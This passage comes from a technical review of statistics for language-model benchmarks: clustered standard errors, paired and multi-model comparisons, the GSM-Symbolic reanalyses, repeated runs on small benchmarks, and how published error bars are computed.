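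Neither method can make up for information missing from the sample. Qiu tested a bootstrap that resamples whole repositories on sets of 40 SWE-bench tasks. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the full-benchmark score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and never with one. With one repository, intervals that ignored clustering contained that score 83% of the time. A clustered interval can therefore be less reliable than one that ignores clustering when the sample has very few clusters.

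Qiu corrects for the correlation by estimating it from other systems' results on the same benchmark and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. With estimates from ten earlier submissions, coverage returned to 94% or 95%, even for tasks from one repository, and three submissions predicted the spread almost as well. The method requires public item-level results and works best for a typical system. The correlation within repositories ranged from about 0.01 to 0.07 across submissions, so an estimate from other submissions can be wrong for a particular one.

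### When a group is a cluster

Almost any evaluation contains groups of questions with similar scores, such as questions that share a subject, difficulty level or format. Statisticians disagree about which of these groups call for clustering.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, say that correlation within groups is not enough to decide whether to cluster standard errors. For an average, the decision depends on how the sample was drawn, which can't be determined from the data. If a researcher picks individuals at random from a population, the ordinary standard error is correct even if people in the same region resemble one another, and clustering by region makes the interval too wide. If the researcher first picks some regions and then individuals within them, clustering is necessary because other regions might have given a different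 result.

The study also shows that the usual formula overstates the standard error when the sample includes most of the clusters in the population. In a regression of earnings on college attendance with US census data, clustering by state raised the standard error from 0.0012 to 0.0269. The study's own method, which accounts for every state being in the data, gave 0.0035.

MacKinnon and colleagues take the other main view, which treats the data as the output of a random process. Shared shocks within a group are part of that process, so a researcher needs to allow for them even if the data include every group. They warn against the opposite mistake, clustering at too fine a level, which makes tests reject far too often. The problem grows with the number of observations per cluster.

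For DROP, the two views agree on clustering by passage. DROP uses 588 of many possible passages, and a different set would have produced different questions. Anthropic likewise advises clustering on the "unit of randomization", such as the passage. The views differ for groups that the benchmark covers completely. If a test always includes the same 14 school subjects in the same proportions, Abadie and colleagues' argument implies that a claim about those subjects needs no clustering by subject, while a claim about subjects in general needs clustering and would rest on 14 clusters.

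An experiment by Qiu with MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, supports the sampling view. Qiu divided the problems into 35 groups by subject and difficulty and estimated a correlation of 0.40 within groups. Qiu then simulated evaluations with the same problems and correlations, changing only how the problems were drawn. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when each evaluation took all its problems from 12 of the groups, but 99% of the time when evaluations kept the mix of groups fixed.

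Qiu's SWE-bench results show the second effect that Abadie and colleagues describe. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks. Drawing five tasks from each of eight of these repositories gave a spread 0.96 times as large as drawing 40 tasks at random. A calculation that ignored how few repositories were available predicted a spread 1.24 times as large.

MGSM has two possible kinds of cluster, since every item belongs to both a problem and a language. Miller clusters by problem, which suits a claim about new problems in the same ten languages. A claim that also covers new languages needs two-way clustering, for which MacKinnon and colleagues give the variance as

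variance clustered by problem + variance clustered by language − variance clustered by both.

The last term prevents double counting. On MGSM it is the ordinary variance, because each problem appears once in each language. But with only ten languages, the second term would be unreliable.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of how language models adapt to a user's ideology, applies two-way clustering to models' answers to 116 survey questions under up to 2,700 invented biographies. Clustering changed the standard errors but not the estimates. The large effect of ideology remained significant, while several small effects of race and age did not.

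### More than two models

Miller's formulas compare two models at a time, but a leaderboard involves many comparisons. Mandujano Reyes extends the approach to any number of models that answer the same questions. The first step is a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether all the models are equally good after accounting for each question's difficulty. This is equivalent to Miller's paired test when there are only two models. When there are more, a significant result indicates only that some of the models differ, so pairwise tests, corrected for the number of comparisons, are needed to identify which ones.

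In a simulation of four equally good models, the six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. The rate was 4% with a Bonferroni correction and 5% for the overall test. The uncorrected rate was below the 26% expected from six independent tests because the pairs share models, so their results are partly redundant.

The six real models from section 1 are small open models, tested on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The overall test gives p = 0.0005 when it accounts for the shared questions and 0.013 when it does not. Five of the 15 pairs differ at the 0.05 level, and three still do after correction. Average scores run from 23.8% to 29.1%, and the largest gap between neighbors in the ranking is 1.6 points, about 1.3 typical paired standard errors. The data separate some models near the top from some near the bottom but do not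 support a full ranking.

Mandujano Reyes also fits a mixed model, which treats the differences between subjects and between questions as random, and presents it as a general version of Miller's clustered formulas. This is right for a single model's score if the correlation is the same in every cluster, but not for the gap between two models, because the subject and question terms are the same for every model and cancel in the subtraction. The mixed model therefore assumes that the two models' score differences on questions in the same cluster are uncorrelated, and its standard error for a gap, 1.30 points, is almost identical to the 1.28 of an ordinary paired test. To capture what Miller's formula measures, it would need another term that lets each model do better or worse on particular clusters.

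### Clustering in software

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that computes confidence intervals, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons from a table with one row per item. Its `cluster_ci` function builds intervals by resampling whole clusters, so it can handle questions that share a passage as well as repeated answers to one question. Chandrahas attributes Miller's threefold increase in standard errors to repeated sampling, but that figure comes from DROP, where the questions share passages.

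The library makes it easier to pair than to cluster. Its standard table has columns for the item, model, score, benchmark or category, and repeat number, but none for the passage or original question that items share. The paired permutation test flips the sign of each item's difference separately, which assumes that items are independent, and the paper describes no version that flips whole clusters. A user who compares two models on MGSM with this test would get the paired but unclustered analysis, which made the fictional gap look most significant. The function cluster_ci, which bootstraps over clusters, needs a reasonable number of them.

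As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalyzes the Llama 3 report's accuracy figures for nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking are not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Because the item-level scores are not public, Chandrahas uses a test that assumes the models answered separate sets of questions, and notes that a paired test could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps.

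All three gaps would probably pass the Holm correction if the analysis paired the models' scores on each question. The published accuracies put each gap at 2.2 to 2.4 unpaired standard errors. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.3, pairing would shrink the standard errors by 16%. That correlation is the bottom of the range Anthropic found among leading models. The gaps would then be 2.6 to 2.8 standard errors, which is enough to pass the correction.

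## GSM-Symbolic: maths questions generated from templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) created clusters on purpose, unlike DROP and MGSM, where they are a side effect of the design. The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each of 100 school math problems and tested whether language models solved the new versions as well as the originals. Most models did worse, and the paper became widely known as evidence that language models do not reason.

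### From 100 problems to 5,000

The problems come from GSM8K, a public collection of word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. Because GSM8K is popular, its test questions may have entered the training data of many models, which could then recall solutions instead of working them out. In one problem, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. Its template keeps the wording but replaces the names and numbers with variables. Each variable has a range, and conditions ensure that the quantities add up.

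The 5,000 generated questions form 50 sets, each with one version of every template. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, from open models with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and put eight worked examples before each question. For 22 of the 25 models, the average score over the 50 sets was lower than the score on the 100 original questions. The median drop was 5.9 percentage points.

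Mirzadeh and colleagues also made harder versions of the questions with one or two extra clauses. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds an irrelevant remark, such as a note that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Accuracy on GSM-NoOp fell by up to 65%. They hypothesized that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

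### One score from 100 questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the drop by running a one-sample t-test for each model, comparing the average of the 50 set scores with the original score. They report a significant difference for nearly every model. However, the test treats the original score as exact, although it is an estimate from 100 answers. Generating more sets makes the average of the new versions more precise, but it doesn't make the original score more precise.

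Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalyzed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a post that later appeared in ICLR Blogposts as *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Their null model gives each language model a single probability p of answering any question correctly, whether original or generated, and treats all answers as independent. The number of correct answers in a set of 100 then follows a binomial distribution with variance 100 × p(1 − p).

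From this they computed a 95% Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, around each model's original score. Llama3-8B-instruct scored 74% on the original questions, with an interval of about 65% to 82%, and its scores on the 50 generated sets ranged from about 69% to 81%. GPT-4o scored 95% on the originals, with an interval of about 89% to 98%, and its scores on the generated sets ranged from about 91% to 98%. The variation between sets is no larger than this simple model predicts, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had called it noteworthy.

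Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's two accuracies with Fisher's exact test, which is unrelated to Fisher's method of combining p-values. At the 5% level, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did significantly worse on the new versions, and Llama3-8b did significantly better.

Two of those four results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, probably come from a copying error in the original data. The published table includes five pairs of a base model and its instruction-trained version, and both models in each pair have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions of the questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models. For all five pairs, the shared average is closer to the rerun score of the instruction-trained model.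 In the rerun, Gemma-7b fell by 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama3-8b fell by 7.6 points instead of rising by 13.6. Długosz and colleagues suggest that changes in the model files and small differences in prompts explain such gaps between the published and rerun results, but neither would produce identical scores for two different models.

### Versions of one template

Under the null model in the reanalysis, a language model is equally likely to answer every question correctly, but templates differ in difficulty, and all versions of a hard template tend to be hard. Phi-2's set scores have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, less than the 4.9 that independent answers would produce, because every set contains the same 100 templates. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.48 between answers to versions of the same template. By the design effect formula in section 5, Phi-2's 5,000 answers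 are about as informative about new templates as 205 independent ones.

The same dependence makes the comparison with the originals more precise, because each original shares its template with 50 versions. Template difficulty affects both averages equally, so it cancels in the subtraction. If the originals are no easier than their versions, they form a 51st set, and their score should vary around the average as much as the other set scores do. The standard error of the drop is therefore the standard deviation of the set scores, multiplied by √(1 + 1/50) to allow for the uncertainty in the average.

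The table applies three analyses to Phi-3-medium, which scored 89.0% on the originals and averaged 82.5% on the new versions.

| Analysis | Standard error of the drop | Drop in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score treated as exact | 0.4 | 16.1 | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| All answers treated as independent | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Originals treated as a 51st set | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.03 |

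The t-test of Mirzadeh and colleagues greatly exaggerates the evidence, while assuming independence understates it. Among the 20 models left after excluding the five base models with copied scores, six drops are significant in the 51st-set analysis, compared with two under Fisher's exact test. The drops for Phi-2 and Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 remain significant after a Holm correction. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that their intervals were wider than the observed variation and named shared templates as the likely reason, but they had no item-level results to correct for this.

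Długosz and colleagues used the results from their rerun to fit a mixed model for each language model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the template's difficulty and on whether the question is an original or a generated version. They then refitted it 2,000 times, resampling whole templates each time. Eight of the 20 language models showed a significant drop in accuracy when considered alone. After a Holm correction, only Phi-2 did, with a fall from 60.0% to 39.7%.

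They conclude that the drop is much less common than Mirzadeh and colleagues implied. A count of significant results can't establish that, for the reasons given in section 3. The standard error of a typical drop is about 3 points, so a true drop of 6 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points.

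### Models that answer the same questions

Ivanova and colleagues also tested the models together. Because many of the 25 models were different sizes or versions of the same model, and so were not independent, they chose two sets of seven. One set contained the latest and largest instruction-trained model of each family, and the other replaced three of these with smaller models from the same families.

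They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the seven changes by size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the trend. In the set of largest models, only Llama3-8b-instruct improved, and its change was the second smallest, so the sum is 2. Of the 128 possible patterns of rises and falls, 3 give a sum of 2 or less. If all the patterns were equally likely, the probability of such a sum would be 3/128, or 0.023. This is the one-sided p-value, and the two-sided one is twice that, 0.047. For the set with the smaller relatives, the p-values are 0.039 one-sided and 0.078 two-sided.

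ICLR Blogposts published this as "some, albeit weak, evidence" of a decline. Even that may be too strong, because the test assumes that the seven changes are independent. Choosing unrelated models removes the dependence that comes from similar training, but all seven models still answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to be easier than typical versions of their templates, every model's drop would look too large. If this chance difference in difficulty were the only source of error and no model had a real drop, all seven changes would have the same sign, and the two-sided test would always give a p-value of 0.016, the smallest possible with seven models.

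The size of the problem depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. The next table shows tests of the average drop, with its standard error calculated from each model's variation between sets. The average drop was 3.5 points for the seven largest models in the 2024 scores and 5.3 points for the 20 open models in the rerun.

| Correlation between models' errors | Seven models: standard error | p-value | Twenty models: standard error | p-value |
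|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.7 | below 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 0.22 | 3.0 | 0.08 |

At a correlation of 0.3, going from seven models to 20 hardly reduces the standard error, because the additional models answer the same original problems. Adding original problems would reduce it far more. The true correlation is unknown, but the rerun's item-level results would allow a direct estimate. The correlations between models' item scores in section 1 can't be used instead, because they include shared difficulty, which cancels here.

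The average drop across the 20 open models stays significant unless the correlation exceeds about 0.75, so it is probably real. Three models improved and GPT-4o changed by only 0.1 points in Mirzadeh and colleagues' own figures, so their claim that all models decline is wrong. The average drop also doesn't describe language models in general, because the 20 models come from four developers and have at most 27 billion parameters each.

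### Larger numbers in the new versions

A real drop can have causes other than weak reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models had seen the original questions in training, and Ivanova and colleagues add that the new questions may be harder. In the toy problem, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14. The template draws totals between 100 and 500 and answers between 85 and 200, so it could never generate the original problem.

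To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths. They then predicted how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original, a difference of 4.5 points. Its actual drop across all templates was 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. This evidence comes from a single template, and Ivanova and colleagues present it as a reason to investigate further.

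Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered arithmetic unimportant because most answers have fewer than five digits. They checked the calculations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote out in its solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. But small differences add up over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, the chance of at least one arithmetic mistake would rise from 4.3% to 6.6%, which would account for about 2 points of this model's 7.9-point drop.

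Długosz and colleagues found larger numbers throughout the dataset, with a gap of up to 12 percentage points between the cumulative distributions of the integers in the two sets of questions. They give a p-value below 0.001, calculated as if every integer were independent, even though 50 versions share each template. The shift needs no test, because both sets of questions are fixed. It matters for its effect on accuracy, which they estimated by adding a measure of the numbers' total length to their mixed model. In four of the eight models with a significant drop, the drop was then no longer significant, but it did not disappear. In Phi-3.5-mini, for example, the odds of a correct answer on a new version were 0.33 times those on an original before the adjustment and 0.59 times after it.

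A more direct experiment had the models write short Python programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2, which had fallen by 20.3 points with the original prompt, rose from 63.0% on the original questions to 66.6% on the new versions. With a more structured program format, it fell by 2.2 points, which was not significant. Inability to set up the calculation therefore doesn't explain most of its drop. Arithmetic isn't the whole explanation for every model, because in six of the eight the drop also lost significance when the only change to the prompt was rewording the worked examples. In five of those six, it lost significance under all four alternative prompts. Długosz and colleagues interpret this as partial reliance on familiar patterns but can't rule out extreme sensitivity to format.

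### The reply from the original authors

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so it is wrong to assume a single probability of success for all questions. They would instead ask whether a model that solves an original problem also solves it when only the names are changed, which Gemma2-9b sometimes failed to do.

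This reply supports a different claim, that models are inconsistent, which doesn't depend on scores dropping from the originals. That claim holds because every set contains the same templates, so a model that treated all versions of a problem alike would get the same score on each set, but the published standard deviations range from 1.6 to 4.4 points. Inconsistency doesn't show an absence of reasoning, though, because a solver who reasons correctly can still make occasional mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people also make such mistakes and believe they are very rare, but they report no measurements of people.

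The argument from variance is weaker. GSM-Symbolic reports that accuracy falls and variance rises in all models as problems get longer, and takes the rising variance as a sign that pattern-matching is getting harder. Ivanova and colleagues point out that variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is largest when p is 0.5, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% automatically raises the variance. The same formula predicts that variance should shrink as accuracy falls in models that start below 50%. This happens with Gemma2b, whose accuracy falls from 24.5% on the shortest problems to 1.5% on the longest, while its standard deviation falls from 3.9 to 1.6 points. The formula does not explain everything, since it caps the standard deviation for 100 independent answers at 5 points and Phi-3.5-mini reached 6.3 on the longest problems.

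### Irrelevant remarks and newer models

The drop on GSM-NoOp remains clearly significant in the reanalysis. It is significant in all 25 models by Fisher's exact test, and the Wilcoxon test gives its minimum two-sided p-value of 0.016 for both sets of seven. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. Sampling error in the original problems can't explain a drop that large, even if it affected every model equally.

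The interpretation is less secure. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 generated questions, ten from each template. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replication used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new remarks, which produced 945 usable questions. On these, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected remark said that some three-point basketball shots were later reviewed and confirmed as two-pointers, which a reader might reasonably take into account. On the 117 questions that passed, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and the intervals for these drops, clustered by template, all included zero.

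With so few questions, a drop of a few points can't be ruled out, and the two AI judges often disagreed about which remarks were ambiguous. But the drops were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger selection that the other judge approved, which was about 36% of the questions. At least for these three models, most of the apparent failure seems to come from treating ambiguous remarks as meaningful. Without Apple's questions, nobody can check whether the same is true of the 2024 results.

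*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the ordinary generated problems as largely solved by newer models, so the 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. More demanding rewrites still lower scores. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates variants of GSM8K that change a problem's meaning as well as its surface, and reports results for five large models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick. When the variants were not filtered, the drops ranged from 1.1% for Grok 3 (p = 0.17) to 4.8% for Llama 3.1 405B (p < 0.0001). With the strictest filter, all five models lost 12% to 14%, and each drop was significant on its own. The five p-values are not independent confirmations, because the models were tested on the same questions. Variants with a new meaning may also be harder problems.

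## Small benchmarks answered many times

GSM-Symbolic multiplied its questions by rewriting them, but a cheaper way to get thousands of answers from a small benchmark is to run it repeatedly. Many demanding benchmarks are small because good questions are expensive. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives several examples, including a math contest with 15 problems, MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and CUAD, a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost about $2 million to build. Extra runs require only computing time, but they can't provide the information that more questions would.

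### Thirty questions, 64 runs each

Suppose a model answers each of 30 questions 64 times and gets half of the 1,920 answers right. Let p be its probability of answering a given question correctly. Across the questions, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the model almost always gets some questions wrong and almost always gets others right.

As in section 1, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 (the variance of p) and the within-question variance is 1/6 (the average of p(1 − p), or 1/2 − 1/3). They add up to 1/4, the variance of a fair coin flip.

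The 64 runs cut the within-question variance from 0.167 to 0.003 but leave the between-question variance at 0.083. An analyst can calculate three different standard errors from these numbers, and each measures a different kind of uncertainty.

| Calculation | Standard error | How much would the score vary if the model answered... |
|---|---|---|
| √(0.25 / 1,920) | 1.1 points | 1,920 different questions, once each? |
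| √((0.083 + 0.003) / 30) | 5.4 points | 30 new questions of the same kind, 64 times each? |
| √(0.003 / 30) | 0.9 points | the same 30 questions, another 64 times each? |

The first figure applies to an experiment that nobody ran. The second and third are the standard errors of generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy, the two quantities from section 1. For a claim about new questions, the 1,920 answers provide about as much information as 87 answers to separate questions, and more runs on the same questions could not raise that number above 90.

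The next table shows other ways to spend the same effort.

| Questions | Runs of each | Standard error for new questions | Standard error for the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 8 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 64 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 240 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 1,920 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The first few runs of each question reduce the standard error for new questions considerably, but going from 8 runs to 64 barely changes it. Using the same number of answers to cover 240 questions instead of 30 would cut it by more than half.

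With real data, an analyst can estimate both standard errors without knowing how p is spread. The standard deviation of the 30 question averages, divided by √30, gives the standard error for new questions and already includes the noise between runs. To get the standard error for the same questions, the analyst computes a(1 − a)/63 for each question, where a is the share of its 64 answers that were right, adds up the 30 results, takes the square root and divides by 30.

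Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models. Pairing their answers by question removes the variation in difficulty that the models share, so run-to-run noise makes up more of the variation that remains. If both models have the even spread above and their values of p have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap on new questions falls from 11.1 points with one run to 3.6 with 64. The remaining error comes almost entirely from questions that suit one model better than the other, which more runs can't average out.

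New versions of old questions have a similar limit. Qiu simulated evaluations of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, with 16 attempts at each, using answers from a small math model. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.24 points when they were ten versions each of ten templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

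### Intervals from a few dozen questions

Even with the right standard error, a confidence interval can be poor when there are few questions. The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (the CLT in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper), under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed.

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from the range 0 to 1, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy and benchmark size, and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. An exact calculation for the same setup gives about 87% with 30 questions, 77% with 10 and 50% with 3.

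Most of the shortfall comes from scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 15 contest problems right, the estimated variance is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. The bootstrap has the same problem, because resampling 15 right answers always produces 15 right answers. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width error bars from both methods in real results on a 15-problem contest, along with normal-approximation bars that extended above 100%.

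For a single score they recommend either the Wilson interval, which Ivanova and colleagues used in section 6, or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method first treats every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After c right answers and w wrong ones, the model's accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + c and 1 + w, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. For 15 right answers out of 15, the Bayesian interval runs from 79% to 99.8% and the Wilson interval from 80% to 100%.

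Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem. In a second simulation, questions came in groups whose accuracies varied around the model's overall accuracy. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered interval contained the true value often enough at small sizes. Only the interval from a Bayesian model with the same grouping did so at every size. This method draws thousands of pairs of values, one for the overall accuracy and one for the similarity within groups. It weights each pair by how well those values predict the number of right answers in every group, then computes the interval from the weighted draws.

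The simulations somewhat favor the Bayesian intervals because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. When they tried accuracies that didn't match this assumption, such as mostly high ones, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation. They have no objection to the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of independent questions.

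The grouped model also suits repeated runs, with each question as a group and its runs as the members. The simple beta formula doesn't suit them, because it repeats the earlier mistake, in Bayesian form, of treating every answer as independent. With 960 right and 960 wrong answers from the 30-question example, it gives a standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

Rerunning a benchmark is easy to confuse with testing on new questions. The lay summary of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* on the conference website explains confidence intervals by saying that models don't always give the same answer and describing what would happen if researchers ran the benchmark many times. The 0.9-point figure describes that variation between runs. The paper's own intervals are for a model's underlying accuracy, so they also have to account for the choice of questions.

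### Bars computed "within problems"

Some error bars that AI companies published in 2026 measure only the variation between runs. In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), each model made five attempts at each of 76 biology data-analysis problems that human experts could solve. The figure caption reads, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems."

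Read literally, this means that a computer draws five results at random, with replacement, from the five for each problem and averages the draws over all 76 problems. It repeats this many times and measures how much the average varies. Every round includes the same 76 problems, so the error bar leaves out the between-question variance. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, complains that the label doesn't make clear what Anthropic computed, including whether the bars are standard errors or confidence intervals.

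The omission probably matters a lot here, because Anthropic found that the models mostly solved each of these 76 problems either every time or never. Resampling five identical results always gives the same average, so such problems add nothing to the error bar. In an invented example with this pattern, a model always solves 50 of the problems, never solves 20, and solves the other six three times out of five, for a score of 70.5%. Bootstrapping within problems gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while resampling whole problems gives 5.0.

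With only five attempts per problem, the method also underestimates the noise between runs, because the variance within each resampled problem is on average a fifth too small. This matters more for the problems that human experts could not solve. According to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Releases BioMysteryBench To Evaluate AI Capabilities In Bioinformatics Research*, a much larger share of the correct answers on these problems came from ones that a model solved only once or twice in five attempts.

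This kind of error bar can support a claim about the fixed set of problems, such as that another laboratory should expect to reproduce the score, but it can't support the claim that one model is better at bioinformatics than another.

Anthropic also published a chart of how many problems each model solved zero, one, two, three, four or five times. Readers can use it to calculate the missing standard error for each model, because the counts give the model's average score on every question. They can't calculate the standard error of the gap between two models, because that requires knowing which problems each one solved.

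Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, uses a different error bar for its own bioinformatics results. It runs the whole benchmark three times and shows the standard error across the three scores. This also leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, and three scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. If the scores are normally distributed, a bar of one standard error on each side contains the long-run score only 58% of the time, compared with 68% when there are many runs. A 95% interval would need 4.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

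One advantage of comparing whole runs is that it can detect disturbances that affect all the answers in a run, such as an overloaded server. Neither method detects a condition that stays the same across runs. For example, engineers at Anthropic varied the memory available to a model on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose with memory and were 1.54 points higher with up to five times the baseline. Repeating the benchmark on a single setup would not reveal that difference.

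An analyst who wants a result to apply to new questions can resample whole questions, keeping each one's runs together. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), an engineering post from the job-search company, compares this with a hierarchical bootstrap that also resamples the runs inside each question. Resampling only the questions already accounts for the model's randomness, because noise between runs makes the question averages vary more. The post mentions the worry that keeping the runs fixed might understate this randomness, but resampling them as well counts it twice. With five runs and the even spread of difficulty above, the standard error would be about 11% too large, while with 64 runs the difference is negligible.

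### How many runs a ranking needs

Repeated runs do make rankings on a fixed benchmark more stable. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, gave eight models 105 math problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Each model answered all four versions three times. Ten of the 12 single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs.

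The instability is less serious than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and one swap between two nearly equal models is enough to count a ranking as unstable. The finding that three runs remove every swap is true by definition, because the three-run ranking is the standard of comparison. Two runs removed about 83% of the swaps, but they make up two-thirds of the data behind the three-run ranking.

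The extra runs added little precision. The average standard error fell from 2.88 points with one run to 2.73 with three, a drop of 5%. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues say this roughly follows the rule that the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, but under that rule the drop would be 42%. Their average correlation of 0.68 between runs on the same problem implies a drop of about 11% for a claim about new problems, which is much closer to the observed 5%.

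Their headline intervals are too narrow for such a claim. They give Grok-4 a score of 79.7% with an interval from 74.9% to 83.8%. This is exactly the Wilson interval for 315 independent answers, but there were only 105 problems. A correlation of 0.77 between runs is typical of Grok-4's settings and at the lower end of what they call good reliability. With that correlation, the interval would run from about 72% to 86%. Their regression comparisons between models do allow for differences between problems.

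In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) ran eleven models 80 times on each of four small sets of contest problems. They then resampled the runs to find how many it took for the ranking to match the 80-run ranking and stay the same. Rankings by average accuracy took about 27 runs to settle for one contest and 44 for another. Rankings by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, took about 49 and 70 runs for the same contests and often failed to settle for the other two.

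That is good evidence for preferring average accuracy to pass@k when ranking models. Hariri and colleagues present the better method as Bayesian, but they prove that with their default assumptions it always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. The Bayesian method adds an interval and a rule against declaring a winner when two intervals overlap.

The interval covers only the fixed set of questions, because the formula adds up the uncertainty in each question's p and has no term for the choice of questions. For the 30-question example, it gives about 0.9 points. If two models had 95% intervals built from that figure, the intervals would stop overlapping once the gap reached 3.6 points. The paired standard error for new questions, calculated earlier, was also 3.6 points, so treating non-overlapping intervals as a win would mean declaring a winner on a lead of one standard error.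 Hariri and colleagues cite *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, by Bowyer and colleagues, in support of Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks, but their own intervals omit the uncertainty from having few questions, which that paper's intervals include.

### Repeating questions to measure consistency

Some claims require measuring the variation between runs. Three models could all score 50% on a benchmark and differ greatly in reliability. The first always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so it would get a randomly chosen question right four times in a row 50% of the time. The second has the even spread of success rates from the 30-question example and would do so 20% of the time. The third has a 50% chance on every question and would do so about 6% of the time. A single run can't distinguish them, no matter how many questions it includes.

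*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The benchmark, from Google, has 544 prompts in families of four closely related variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and the variants in a family.

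The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a stricter criterion lowers the score even if the model behaves the same way. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61%. The lower score is still useful to someone who plans to automate a task and needs every answer to be right.

The number of families limits how precisely the benchmark can measure consistency in general. The 544 prompts form 136 families, so a pass rate of 85.8% of families has a standard error of about 3 points if the families are independent. The category for causal and counterfactual reasoning has only two families, so its score provides almost no information about that skill, however many times the models answer the prompts.

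Kelly and colleagues built each family of prompts from a seed prompt, which they accepted only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore describe easy-looking tasks that a model had already failed, and models would probably be more consistent on easy tasks chosen at random.

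## Model outputs counted as independent participants

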